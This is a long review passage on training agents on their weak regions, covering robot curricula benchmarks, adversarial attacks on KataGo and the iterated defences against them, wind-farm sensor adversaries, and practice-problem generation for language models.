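To measure worst-case performance, Rutherford and colleagues ran each agent ten times on each of 10,000 random solvable levels. They then took a given percentage of levels, those where the agent did worst, and ran it on them again so that bad luck in the first ten attempts would not lower its score. The average success rate on the second set of attempts estimates the agent's conditional value at risk (CVaR) at that percentage.

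In single-robot navigation, all the methods had similar success rates over the full set of levels, but learnability sampling did better on the worst x% of levels for a wide range of x. It received fewer training updates to make up for its additional testing, so extra computing time does not explain the result. It also did best on the worst levels of a grid-maze task, where most methods performed about equally on mazes designed by hand. With four robots moving at once, it did better on average as well as on the worst levels.

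These are some of the clearest results in favour of targeted training, since the worst cases improved and the average did not fall. But they concern the worst few per cent of 10,000 randomly generated levels, and an adaptive adversary could choose a rarer level than any of these.

In the closest test of oversampling weak regions, Rutherford and colleagues trained an agent on the levels with the highest failure rate, 1 − p, choosing only from solvable levels. This matched learnability sampling on both the worst levels and difficult hand-designed ones. Without the restriction, the method did badly because it kept choosing unsolvable levels.

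The restriction is easy to apply in a maze, where a program can check whether a path to the goal exists, but harder with the car's crashes. Learnability sampling doesn't require such a check, but it skips solvable levels that the agent always fails.

### Comparing agents level by level

Average and worst-case scores can both improve while performance on some levels gets worse, so Rutherford and colleagues also compared pairs of methods level by level. They drew a grid with one method's success rate on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis, and counted the levels in each cell. Levels on the diagonal are equally hard for both methods. If one method is consistently better, most of the remaining levels lie on its side of the diagonal. If the two methods fail on different levels, many levels lie on both sides.

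For the single robot, both methods in each comparison always succeeded on a large number of levels. On the remaining levels, learnability sampling did better more often than the method it was compared with (domain randomisation, PLR or ACCEL). This pattern looks more like an overall improvement than gains on some levels offset by losses on others.

An engineer can make the same comparison between an agent before and after retraining, and two numbers summarise most of it. A is the average change in failure rate over all levels, and M is the average absolute change. Here are both numbers, in percentage points, for the four equally common regions of the original example.

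| Result of retraining | Average change, A | Average size of change, M |
|---|---|---|
| Failures removed | −6 | 6 |
| Failures spread out | 0 | 6 |
| Failures moved | 0 | 14 |

The rise in failures on levels that got worse, averaged over all levels, is (M + A) ÷ 2. This is 0 if retraining removed the failures, 3 if it spread them out and 7 if it moved them. The fall on levels that got better, averaged the same way, is (M − A) ÷ 2. An M much larger than the absolute value of A therefore indicates that failures moved between levels, provided that M is also larger than chance would produce.

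Gilewicz and colleagues account for luck within episodes when they estimate how much identical policies should differ, but not for variation between training runs. Two agents trained by the same method with different random seeds may fail on different levels, so an apparent effect of changing the method could be due to the seeds alone. An engineer can check for this by training a second agent with the unchanged method and comparing it with the first.

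Pooling results across agents can also hide failures. In Gilewicz and colleagues' comparison, each level's success rate combines 40 episodes from five separately trained agents. If each agent always failed on a different level and succeeded on the rest, those five levels would each show a pooled success rate of 80 per cent, even though one agent always failed there. Pooling suits a comparison of training methods, but anyone deploying a particular agent needs that agent's results on each level.

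### Fourteen curricula on five walking robots

The largest recent test of these methods is Gilewicz and colleagues' benchmark from October 2026. They tested 14 curricula (rules for choosing training levels) on five simulated four-legged robots, including Boston Dynamics' Spot and Unitree's Go1, with five training runs for each combination (350 in all). Eight numbers, including slope, stair height and gap width, describe each terrain. The robots cannot see the ground ahead. An episode succeeds if the robot never falls and ends far enough from its starting point.

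Domain randomisation drew terrains uniformly from the full range, and most of them were extremely hard. "Easy" randomisation shrank every feature to a tenth of its sampled size. Another curriculum, common in legged robotics, replaced each terrain with a harder version when at least half the robots on it succeeded, and with an easier one when they covered too little ground. The replay methods used the robust form of PLR, and their scoring episodes counted towards the training budget.

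The main test used 2,048 random terrains at a quarter of full difficulty. The held-out test used regular stairs, slopes, trenches, waves and blocks that no training curriculum had included. The table gives success rates in per cent for Go1 and Google's Barkour robot. The worst-quarter scores are cross-fitted, meaning each terrain's ranking and score come from different episodes.

| Curriculum | Go1, random | Go1, worst quarter | Go1, held-out | Barkour, random | Barkour, worst quarter | Barkour, held-out |
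|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 34.9 | 27.4 | 30.2 | 20.9 | 13.4 | 22.3 |
| PLR, positive value loss | 45.9 | 41.1 | 38.3 | 33.5 | 21.7 | 37.0 |
| PLR, learnability | 45.1 | 39.9 | 40.5 | 31.1 | 19.4 | 45.2 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 53.7 | 50.1 | 45.1 | 54.7 | 45.4 | 38.3 |
| ACCEL, learning progress | 64.0 | 63.7 | 40.4 | 59.0 | 49.2 | 30.1 |
| Easy randomisation | 61.6 | 60.4 | 38.6 | 59.5 | 48.4 | 28.3 |
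| Promotion by success | 62.3 | 60.9 | 45.8 | 60.1 | 51.9 | 42.8 |

Replaying high-scoring levels clearly beat domain randomisation on these two robots, even though scoring used about a fifth of the replay budget. On the other three robots, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. On random terrain, easy levels without scoring gave both robots a larger gain than PLR did, but on held-out terrain PLR was clearly better for Barkour.

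Training on easy levels improved performance even on the hardest random terrain. At full difficulty, Go1 succeeded on 3.9 per cent of levels after domain randomisation, which had trained it on exactly that distribution, 13.2 per cent after easy randomisation, and 19.1 per cent after promotion by success. A robot that falls almost every time gets little reward to learn from, so it learns less from practising directly on its failures than on terrain it can partly manage.

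Many of those failures may also have been unavoidable. With promotion by success, Barkour solved 5.0 per cent of all full-difficulty terrains. It solved 8.8 per cent of the terrains that at least one of the 70 Barkour training runs had solved in a separate set of attempts. These figures imply that more than 40 per cent of the terrains were not solved by any run in that set. A curriculum that picked terrains by failure rate alone would have spent much of its time on them.

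### Who did well in the worst quarter

A leading group contains the best method and any that are not significantly worse. On four of the five robots, every method in the leading group on the worst quarter was also in the leading group overall. The methods with the best averages did not achieve them by performing worse on the hardest levels. On Spot, the fifth robot, the groups differed, but all 14 methods were within 3.8 points of each other on the random terrains.

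W01-TEK, a robot built at Wrocław University of Science and Technology, shows that sometimes there is no weak region to find. After domain randomisation, it succeeded 84.5 per cent of the time on all the quarter-difficulty terrains and 84.6 per cent on the worst quarter of them, so failing on a terrain in one pass did not predict failing on it in the next. The robot also failed about 13 per cent of the time on flat ground, so most of its failures probably had little to do with terrain. Choosing the worst terrains for further training at this difficulty would mean training on noise. At full difficulty the terrain did matter, and the robot succeeded 16 per cent of the time on the worst quarter, compared with 36 per cent overall.

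Some failures come from the test itself, because each episode includes random steering commands, and some of these turn the robot so much that it cannot get far enough away. Even a Go1 that followed every command perfectly on flat ground would succeed only about 70 per cent of the time, so the best score of 64.0 per cent is about six points below that limit.

### When the ranking changes on new terrain

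On Go1, Barkour and a third robot, Go2, the method that scored highest on random terrain did not score highest on held-out terrain. But several leading scores were statistically tied, and on each robot at least one method was in the leading group on both tests, so this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The individual comparisons are more convincing. On Barkour, easy randomisation beat learnability replay on random terrain, 59.5 to 31.1 per cent, but lost to it on held-out terrain, 28.3 to 45.2 per cent.

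Tests with one obstacle at a time help explain the reversal, because the two methods left the robot with different weaknesses. Gilewicz and colleagues increased the size of each feature in six steps, with everything else flat, and recorded the largest size that the robot passed half the time. Sizes here are before scaling to each robot's body. With easy randomisation, Barkour crossed gaps of up to 1.5 cm but managed upward stairs of only 3.5 cm and downhill slopes of 11.5 degrees. With learnability replay, it failed at even the narrowest gap but managed stairs of 4.4 cm and slopes of 18.5 degrees.

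The ability to cross narrow gaps seems to explain much of the ranking on random terrain. Six of the 14 methods taught Barkour to cross gaps of some width, and they scored between 51 and 60 per cent on the random terrains. None of the other eight scored above 37 per cent. The random test terrains have gaps of up to 1.5 cm, which is the range in which the methods differ. The held-out trenches are at least 5 cm wide, so being able to cross narrow gaps would help little there.

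The average over "random terrain" thus largely measured one skill. An engineer who saw only that average would conclude that easy randomisation was nearly twice as good as learnability replay. Separate success rates for gaps, stairs and slopes would have shown which weakness each method still had.

### Changing only the score

The benchmark also includes methods that differ only in how they score levels. Replacing positive value loss with learnability in PLR made little difference on the quarter-difficulty terrains, including the worst quarter. On held-out terrain, learnability had the higher average on all five robots, but the gain ranged from less than one point on W01-TEK and Go2 to eight on Barkour.

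This result doesn't reproduce the worst-case advantage that Rutherford and colleagues found in navigation. One possible reason is that Gilewicz and colleagues used the learnability score with PLR's long-lived buffer. The original method regularly rebuilds its selection from a large new sample, which gives it up-to-date success rates and more levels to choose from. PLR's buffer also drew on full-difficulty terrain, where the four robots other than W01-TEK rarely succeeded, so there may have been few levels of intermediate difficulty.

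A newer score, learning progress, comes from a 2026 method for training robots on rough terrain. In the benchmark's version, a level's score is the agent's latest average return there minus its average return on the previous visit. When this score replaced positive value loss, ACCEL's success on random terrain rose from 53.7 to 64.0 per cent on Go1, but its average on held-out terrain fell by 2 to 10 points on all five robots.

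The score handles reshuffling poorly. If the agent gets worse at a level, its learning progress there is negative, so the level falls to the bottom of the ranking and is among the first removed when the buffer is full. The agent then stops training on the levels it is forgetting. Scoring levels by the absolute change in performance would keep them in training.

PAIRED replaces the buffer with an adversary that designs the levels. A second agent trains on the same levels, and the adversary's reward increases with the gap between that agent's best return and the first agent's average return. This should steer the adversary away from impossible levels, where neither agent can score. On Go1's random terrain, PAIRED reached 28.9 per cent, below domain randomisation. On held-out terrain, it reached 37.3 per cent, compared with 30.2 per cent for domain randomisation. It also needed twice as many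 simulated steps, because both agents had to train.

One variant of PAIRED makes the two agents imitate each other. It had the highest average of all 14 methods on every set of terrains for Spot, but on Go2 it succeeded only 0.2 per cent of the time on random terrains and 0.5 per cent even on flat ground.

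## Adversarial training in Go and in control tasks

Most of the tests so far used situations that researchers had chosen in advance or drawn at random. An adaptive adversary is a harder test because it can steer each episode towards whatever the agent handles worst. One of the most thorough tests of this kind involves KataGo, an open-source program that plays Go better than any human. After other researchers found a serious weakness in KataGo, its developer spent more than a year training it on examples of that weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries to see whether the weakness remained.

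### The cyclic weakness

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19, and the player who controls more of the board wins. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo learned the game by playing against itself, which is called self-play. It chooses moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. Researchers measure the search in visits, and KataGo plays better with more visits per move. The December 2023 version needed only 64 visits per move to exceed the highest human rating on record.

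In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang and colleagues found the weakness by training an adversary against a frozen 2022 version of KataGo. The adversary won 97 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, and 72 per cent when it used 10 million. The adversary nonetheless loses to human amateurs.

The adversary wins with one strategy, the cyclic attack. It places a group of stones and lets KataGo surround them. KataGo's surrounding stones eventually join into a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills the empty points next to it. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it can no longer save it, and loses the whole ring at once. *Positional adversarial training*, a web page that accompanies the study, describes a game in which KataGo had its last chance to save the ring at move 210 and lost it at move 217.

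A human player can prevent the capture by taking the adversary's inner group first. Tseng and colleagues say that amateurs can do this almost every time, so KataGo's failures are avoidable, unlike a robot's failures on impossible terrain.

### Training from known bad positions

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began oversampling positions based on the attack by starting 0.08 per cent of the program's self-play games from hand-written examples. He added more positions as online players found other versions of the ring, and the share grew to a few tenths of a per cent.

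The same method had already fixed a different weakness. About 14 per cent of KataGo's self-play games start from positions that rarely come up in ordinary self-play. Some of these positions come from the "Flying Dagger", a notoriously difficult sequence of opening moves in one corner. Early versions of KataGo played it badly, and adding positions from the sequence eventually fixed this. When Tseng and colleagues trained their own Go program without those positions, it misplayed the Flying Dagger and lost to a professional.

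Training on the new positions also stopped the original cyclic attack. The adversary's win rate fell sharply only after several hundred million training steps, but the defended KataGo never lost to it after that.

### New attacks on the defended program

Tseng and colleagues continued training the old adversary against the defended program. The adversary's win rate rose from 0 to as much as 92 per cent, using 8 per cent of the computing power that went into the defence. The win rate depends heavily on how much KataGo searches. The last column of the table compares the total computing power used to train each adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with that used for all of KataGo's training.

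| KataGo version | Adversary | KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Narrow cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Narrow cyclic attack | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
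| May 2024 | Large cyclic attack | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Large cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The narrow cyclic attack almost always builds the same shape inside the ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the defence had removed many of the adversary's other options, so it had to rely on a more specific pattern. This would be progress, but the adversary still won most games at 4,096 visits with that pattern.

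The gift attack exploits a different weakness. To encourage exploration, the researchers started this adversary from a copy of the original one saved before it had learned to use the ring. It learned to set up positions in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. After the adversary captures them, KataGo needs to capture one stone back, but the rules forbid any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. The gift therefore saves a group of the adversary's stones that should have died. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids. The attack's win rate drops sharply when KataGo searches with more than 1,024 visits.

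In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attacks to the program's training data. By May, the gift attack's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91 per cent to 0 per cent (no wins in 200 games), and the narrow cyclic attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 per cent.

Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which learned to build a larger ring. They started from the retrained adversary of 2023 and used 293 more GPU-days (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day), less than 1 per cent of the computing power used to train the KataGo version that the new adversary beat. One of the researchers, a Go expert, also learned the large cyclic attack from game records. Playing without computer help, he beat the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

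### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer could add positions only after someone had found an attack. Tseng and colleagues tried to find and fix weaknesses before attackers did by alternating attack and defence, starting from the undefended 2022 version. In each round, they trained KataGo against the latest adversary until its win rate levelled off, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, they tested the final program against the ninth adversary, which it had not trained against.

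KataGo played 18 per cent of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself. It learned only from its own moves in the games against the adversary, so self-play supplied about 90 per cent of the training data. The researchers chose this mixture after trial runs. When self-play made up 80 per cent of the data or less, KataGo often became much weaker at ordinary Go, which fits the earlier argument for keeping natural episodes in the training mix. At 95 per cent or more, it was slower to learn to resist the adversary. Even with the chosen mixture, the final program lost some general strength, and the original 2022 version beat it in 66 per cent of games at 4,096 visits.

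The final program usually lost only a few per cent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. It kept its earlier defences, probably because games from every previous round stayed in its training data. It did much worse against new adversaries. The ninth adversary, trained with about a quarter of the computing power used to train the program, won 59 per cent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536.

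Two more adversaries trained against the final program but not the intermediate versions. They won 81 and 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 and 5 per cent at 4,096. Both used cyclic attacks. In one, KataGo's ring contained joints that are normally strong, and the adversary won by threatening to split one of them. In the other, the adversary passed on its first few turns before building the ring.

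The nine rounds therefore gave partial protection, mostly when KataGo searched a lot. The original adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended program at high visit counts, but the adversary that attacked the joints stopped improving after 1,401 GPU-days, when it was winning only 4 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. At 256 visits, however, it was winning over 60 per cent of games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended program.

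Even the protection at high visit counts may be weaker than it looks. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found its winning strategy, so a stalled adversary might also improve with more training.

Several intermediate versions of KataGo looked more robust than they were because the adversaries trained against them in rounds five, six and eight did poorly. The ninth adversary later beat all of these versions, even at high visit counts. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier adversaries had become stuck refining mediocre attacks. The next round of defence may also have suffered, because the program may have learned little from practising against a weak adversary.

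Over the nine rounds, the researchers used 5,114 GPU-days training adversaries to find weaknesses, about 18 times the 282 they used training KataGo to fix them. The compute needed to find attacks therefore limited how many rounds they could run.

### Did the failures move?

New attacks kept succeeding after each defence. Either the training moved KataGo's failures to new positions, or KataGo already had those weaknesses and the defence didn't cover them.

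The evidence mostly supports the second explanation. The adversary with the large ring trained against the May 2024 version. It also won 35 per cent of games against the December 2023 version at 65,536 visits, so that weakness existed before the developer added the February positions. The ninth adversary in the iterated experiment beat every earlier version in the series at high visit counts. It also won 36 per cent of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 version, which had gone through a different defence.

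The weakness behind the gift attack seems to predate the defence, since KataGo's developer found that older networks also misjudged the positions involved. The attack's adversary still won no games against the 2022 version, even when KataGo used only 4 visits per move. It had probably specialised so closely in the December 2023 version that it could no longer lead other versions into those positions.

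The failures in Go differ from those in class-wise adversarial training of image classifiers, where putting extra weight on the weakest class raised the error on others. The cyclic failures seemed to come from a type of position missing from training, within a weak region that the developer thought he had covered. The gift attack exploited a separate region that nobody had found.

The win rates don't fully settle the question, because they don't measure how many positions KataGo misjudges. The best attack at 65,536 visits won 35 per cent of games against the December 2023 version and 56 per cent against the May 2024 version, but each adversary specialises in the version it trained against, so this doesn't prove that KataGo got worse. A more direct test would collect positions from every known attack and have each version of KataGo play from all of them. If KataGo lost more often from some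 positions after training on others, that would be clear evidence of reshuffling.

A larger share of targeted games was not enough on its own to defend against cyclic attacks. In the iterated experiment the share was 18 per cent, more than 200 times the initial share in KataGo's official training, and the final program still lost to these attacks. The small share in the official training may also have contributed to the defence's failure, since only a few tenths of a per cent of games started from cyclic positions, perhaps too few for KataGo to learn a general defence. The two experiments differed in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the share.

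The variety of the targeted positions may matter more. Over the nine rounds, the adversaries changed the size of the ring, its place on the board and the shape of the stones inside it. People see these as versions of the same trick, and someone who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against all of them, but KataGo's network doesn't seem to generalise smoothly from one to the next. An engineer who put every cyclic position in a single cluster would therefore treat several weak regions as one, which is another reason to check whether the clusters match the agent's failures.

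### Why KataGo didn't learn the general rule

KataGo's developer suggested that the network's design might be responsible. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbouring patches of the board. Such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which could fail on large groups. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

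The new program reached the level of a top professional but had the same weakness. An adversary trained against it won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits. The original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5 per cent at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which a hybrid of transformer and convolutional designs was more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still misplayed some cyclic positions.

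A small experiment confirmed that the ring caused the error. The researchers built a position on an 11 by 11 board in which Black was winning, but the transformer program gave White a 79.9 per cent chance of winning at 512 visits. When they swapped a single stone to break the ring, the program's estimate for White correctly dropped to 1.7 per cent. With 2,048 visits, the program also judged the original position correctly.

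Tseng and colleagues think self-play is now the most likely cause of the vulnerability. A program that plays only against itself always faces an opponent with its own blind spots, so it may never see an opponent exploit a ring. As the transformer and a convolutional program trained for comparison became stronger at ordinary Go, both became more vulnerable to the original adversary.

They suggest improving adversarial training by developing attack methods that need less compute, so that KataGo could practise against many more adversaries, or by finding training methods that generalise better from a few examples. They are cautiously optimistic because defending against any fixed attack takes little compute, so training against enough attacks might eventually protect against all of them. But nobody knows how many attacks that would take, and nine rounds of adversarial training did not cover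 even all the cyclic ones. They also mention training against a varied population of opponents, and updating the defended program while attackers are still learning to exploit it.

### Retrained fighters and forgetful adversaries

Adam Gleave and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in simulated contests between humanoid robots, which they reported in *Adversarial Policies* (2020). A victim retrained against its adversary learned to resist that opponent. But when they repeated the attack on the retrained victim, they found a new adversary that could beat it with a different method, physically interfering with the victim. They took this as a hopeful sign that repeated retraining might protect against a range of adversaries. The robots were well below human ability, so poor general skill might have explained their weaknesses. KataGo's losses show that a very skilled agent can have such weaknesses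 too.

Repeated retraining can also make both the agent and its adversary forget what they learned earlier. Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, simulated a wind farm with two turbines, one behind the other. The front turbine slows the air that reaches the rear one, so a controller can sometimes raise total power by turning the front turbine slightly away from the wind. An adversary falsified the sensor readings within limits, such as 10 degrees for wind direction and 4 metres per second for wind speed. The controller's score was its power output relative to that of a simple strategy that never turns the turbines away from the wind.

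Quick and colleagues compared three ways to train a controller and an adversary. In the "arms race", each new controller trained only against the latest adversary. In the second method, each controller trained against a random choice from all earlier adversaries and ordinary sensor noise. In the third, one controller and one adversary trained at the same time.

The arms race caused both the controllers and the adversaries to forget earlier skills. The controller from round six had lost most of its ability to cope with ordinary sensor noise, and the one from round nine had lost the ability to work with accurate sensors. The researchers tested each adversary against the same expert controller, which used a physical model of the wind farm. In the first two methods, later adversaries did less damage to this controller than the first adversary had. A controller that trains only against the latest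 adversary gets no practice against attacks that the adversary has stopped using.

Keeping the old adversaries helped in ordinary conditions. The second method performed best with accurate sensors and with ordinary noise in nearly every round, although its agent forgot how to work with accurate sensors after round eight. In Go, keeping old games in the training data also seemed to prevent forgetting, but it didn't stop new attacks.

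Despite the forgetting, the arms race produced the controller with the best worst-case performance. Against the strongest adversaries from all three methods, this controller produced at least 7.9 per cent more power than the simple strategy. A controller trained only with random noise lost 39 per cent in its worst case, when the adversary made the rear turbine's power reading drop to zero. The controller responded by turning the turbines so far that it would probably have broken real ones.

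The size of this advantage is uncertain. Quick and colleagues chose the best of several controllers by its average score against the adversaries, so luck may account for part of its lead. They also warn that results varied greatly between training runs and would almost certainly change with different random seeds. Arms-race adversaries usually beat the controllers they had trained against, so a new adversary trained against the chosen controller might do more damage than those in the comparison.

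### Practising with the most important sensor missing

Wind-farm adversaries can combine false readings in countless ways. There are far fewer possible failures if an agent can lose only one sensor reading at a time. *ADMISSABLE* (Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues, 2026) uses this simpler problem to test a method very close to oversampling weak regions. Each missing reading defines a stratum, so the researchers could list every stratum and test it separately.

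They trained three simulated robots to move forward without falling, and hid one reading in each training episode. Every 5,000 steps, they measured the average return aᵢ that the robot achieved when reading i was missing. They then chose the reading to hide in later episodes with probability

p(i) = [1 ÷ (aᵢ − l + ε)] ÷ Σⱼ [1 ÷ (aⱼ − l + ε)].

Here l is a lower limit on the return, which they set to 0, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The method therefore most often hides the readings whose absence hurts the robot most. If a robot has 105 readings and earns a return of 1,000 when any one of the first 104 is missing, but only 10 when the last is missing, the method would hide the last reading in about 49 per cent of episodes, compared with about 1 per cent under uniform sampling.

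Stahlhofen and colleagues avoided hiding the worst reading every time, because they expected this to make training unstable and cause forgetting. Choosing the hidden reading at random gives the agent some practice in every stratum. In the example, though, each of the other 104 readings would be missing in only about half a per cent of episodes.

The method improved the worst case on all three robots compared with hiding readings uniformly. The advantage was greatest for a four-legged robot with 105 readings and smallest for a one-legged robot with 11. After uniform training, the four-legged robot performed catastrophically without its most important reading, even though it had practised with each reading missing. Uniform sampling gives a robot little practice on each stratum when there are so many.

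This is good evidence that targeted training can raise the performance of the worst known stratum. The score was the lowest return across all the missing readings, so it could not have improved if the same severe failure had only moved from one missing reading to another. Stahlhofen and colleagues report only the worst stratum, so returns on the easier ones could still have fallen. They also tested only the loss of a single reading, and a robot that loses two at once could fail in ways that never appeared in training.

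### When the adversary pushes too hard

Adversarial training can also fail because the adversary makes the task too difficult to learn from. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies adversaries that apply forces to simulated robots. A standard adversary earns more reward when the robot does worse, so it learns to knock the robot over. Once the robot has fallen beyond recovery, it gets little useful practice at walking.

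They defined a risk score R(s) that rises as a robot approaches failure, for example when its torso drops below a certain height. They then changed the adversary's reward from −r to

−(r + R(s)),

where r is the robot's own reward. The adversary now loses reward when the robot is in a high-risk state, so it has less reason to keep pushing a robot that is already about to fall. It can still attack strongly when the robot is stable.

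Wu and colleagues trained a two-legged robot to run and compared this method with one that attacked harder in high-risk states and one that ignored risk. Weaker attacks in high-risk states gave a much higher return and less variation between runs. Stronger attacks there severely destabilised learning and lowered the final return. The comparison covers only one task with five training runs, but it fits the earlier finding that robots learned more from terrain they could partly manage than from terrain where they almost always fell.

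This result doesn't rule out training in weak regions, because starting more episodes in a dangerous state is different from making that state more dangerous. A self-driving car could benefit from more practice at wet junctions, but it may learn nothing if the adversary also makes every junction so slippery that no driver could stop.

The full method also limits disagreement between the two networks that estimate the robot's future return. To test it, Wu and colleagues froze each trained robot and continued to train an adversary against it. Robots trained with their method had the highest average return on all four tasks. On the running task, they averaged 300, compared with 254 for the method it builds on. But the standard deviation was about 47 for both methods, and on a hopping task it was as large as the average. The final test was suitably demanding, but five runs are too few to be confident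 about gains of this size.

### How many adversaries a test needs

The weak adversaries in the middle rounds of the Go experiment made KataGo look safer than it was. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) examined this problem in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, using simulated robots and adversaries that slightly distort the robots' observations.

Andam and colleagues trained robots with six different defences and attacked each one with 432 versions of the same kind of adversary, which differed only in their training settings. The strongest 5 per cent of settings against one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5 per cent against another. Settings that work well against one defence often fail against another, so a test with a few fixed settings can overstate a robot's robustness. In their main comparison, they used 2,328 trained attackers against each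 robot, while earlier studies typically used about 30 to 200.

The table gives the average return without an attack and under the strongest attack the researchers found. The first two methods alternate between training the robot and training an adversary. The third penalises the robot for changing its actions when its observations change slightly. The last, Advis, is the researchers' own method and uses ordinary training episodes to estimate how much an attack could reduce the return.

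| Training method | Half-cheetah, no attack | Half-cheetah, attacked | Hopper, no attack | Hopper, attacked | Walker, no attack | Walker, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary distorts observations directly | 5,401 | 343 | 3,261 | 869 | 6,132 | 222 |
| Adversary chooses a harmful action to induce | 4,294 | 1,934 | 3,106 | 615 | 5,781 | 1,624 |
| Penalty for changing actions | 4,903 | 3,796 | 3,555 | 1,129 | 6,129 | 401 |
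| Advis | 4,781 | 4,111 | 2,600 | 1,569 | 4,627 | 2,155 |

The robots that trained against the first kind of adversary did well without an attack but very badly under the strongest one. On two of the three tasks, both methods that used an adversary did worse under attack than the simple penalty. This could be partly because all the methods trained for the same two million steps, which may suit some better than others. Advis had the best worst-case results on all three tasks, but without an attack its robots scored lower than most of the others on Hopper and Walker.

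Andam and colleagues also show that a robot with the best average over all attackers can still fail catastrophically against some of them. They therefore compare robots by CVaR, the average performance against a chosen fraction of the most damaging attackers. On the Walker task, Advis did better than the penalty method when that fraction was 2 per cent or less, but worse when it was larger. An engineer who expects a determined attacker would choose Advis, while one who expects a wider mix of attackers might prefer the penalty method.

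## Language-model agents trained on their own failures

A language model becomes an agent when a program turns its output into actions, such as running code, searching the web or sending email. Developers have begun to train these agents on their own failures, using practice problems for skills the agents lack and attacks that have misled them.

### What a state is when the agent works in text

The state of a language-model agent includes the conversation so far, the output of every tool it has used, its progress on the task, and things outside the conversation. *RSIBench-Data* (2026), a benchmark in which agents create training data for other models, lists files, databases, terminal sessions and tool settings among the things a practice task may need at the start.

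Text has no obvious variables comparable to a car's speed or the wetness of a road. Two long conversations may differ by only one sentence in an email, and that sentence may determine whether the agent should send a file. Researchers therefore usually define regions by topic, skill or type of failure, and often have another language model assign the labels. *RSIBench-Data* also suggests grouping by tool, code repository or length of interaction. These groups are not always strata, which must not overlap, because one task may need several skills.

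### Practice problems for weak skills

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) clusters test questions by the skill they require. A language model first describes the skill behind each question without mentioning the question's details. K-means then groups similar descriptions and splits each group repeatedly until every question is in its own group. This produces a tree with broad skills near the top and narrow ones below. GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1 per cent of questions about combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1 per cent of those about analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

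The method finds weaknesses by working down the tree and testing whether accuracy in each group is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a group only if all its large enough subgroups also fall significantly below the threshold, so that a weakness in abstract algebra isn't reported as a weakness in all of algebra. Running many tests will flag some groups by chance, and Zeng and colleagues don't correct for this. But they checked the weak groups on separate questions, and accuracy there generally stayed below the threshold.

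A language model then wrote new training problems, each aimed at a randomly chosen weakness. For comparison, it wrote the same number from a general description of what the benchmark tests. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the targeted data raised accuracy 2.5 times as much as the general data did. It also gave the largest gain on a test of data-science programming. This is good evidence that targeted data can beat an equal amount of untargeted data, but the scores are overall accuracies, so some of the trained model's stronger skills could have declined.

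On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models on a group of questions about ethical and inclusive communication. This apparent weakness was a fault in the test, because many of the questions were toxic requests and voters tended to prefer models that complied. Training GPT-4 to win those votes would have made it less safe.

Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SwS*, look for weaknesses during reinforcement learning. They first train a model on a set of maths problems and record its accuracy on each problem in every pass. A problem counts as a weakness if accuracy never reaches 50 per cent and tends to fall over time. (Read literally, this excludes problems the model never solves, because accuracy that stays at zero doesn't fall.) Other language models extract the concepts behind these problems and combine them into new problems. Each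 branch of mathematics gets a share of the new problems proportional to its failure rate.

The method then discards problems that are too easy or too hard, for example by keeping only those the model solves 25 to 75 per cent of the time. The reason lies in the training algorithm, which makes a group of attempts at each problem and gives an attempt with reward r the score

(r − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

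If all attempts succeed or all fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When rewards are 0 or 1, their variance is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This is the learnability score from the navigation experiments.

Liang and colleagues added 40,000 new problems and compared the result with continued training on the original problems for the same number of steps. Average accuracy over eight maths benchmarks rose from 46.7 to 56.7 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 60.7 to 68.4 per cent for a 32-billion-parameter one. Some of the gain is due to luck. On one benchmark, a 2025 competition, the larger model went from 6.7 to 40.0 per cent with one attempt per problem, but only from 24.6 to 31.8 per cent when averaged over 32 attempts. Using the 32-attempt scores for both competitions that have them reduces the average gain to 8.3 points for the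 smaller model and 4.3 for the larger.

The comparison also combines the effect of targeting with the effect of having new problems. To separate them, Liang and colleagues drew 40,000 problems from an existing library, either to match the smaller model's weaknesses or at random. Training on the matched problems led to higher accuracy, overall and on competition problems. The model soon solved many of the random problems on every attempt, and it learned nothing more from them after that.

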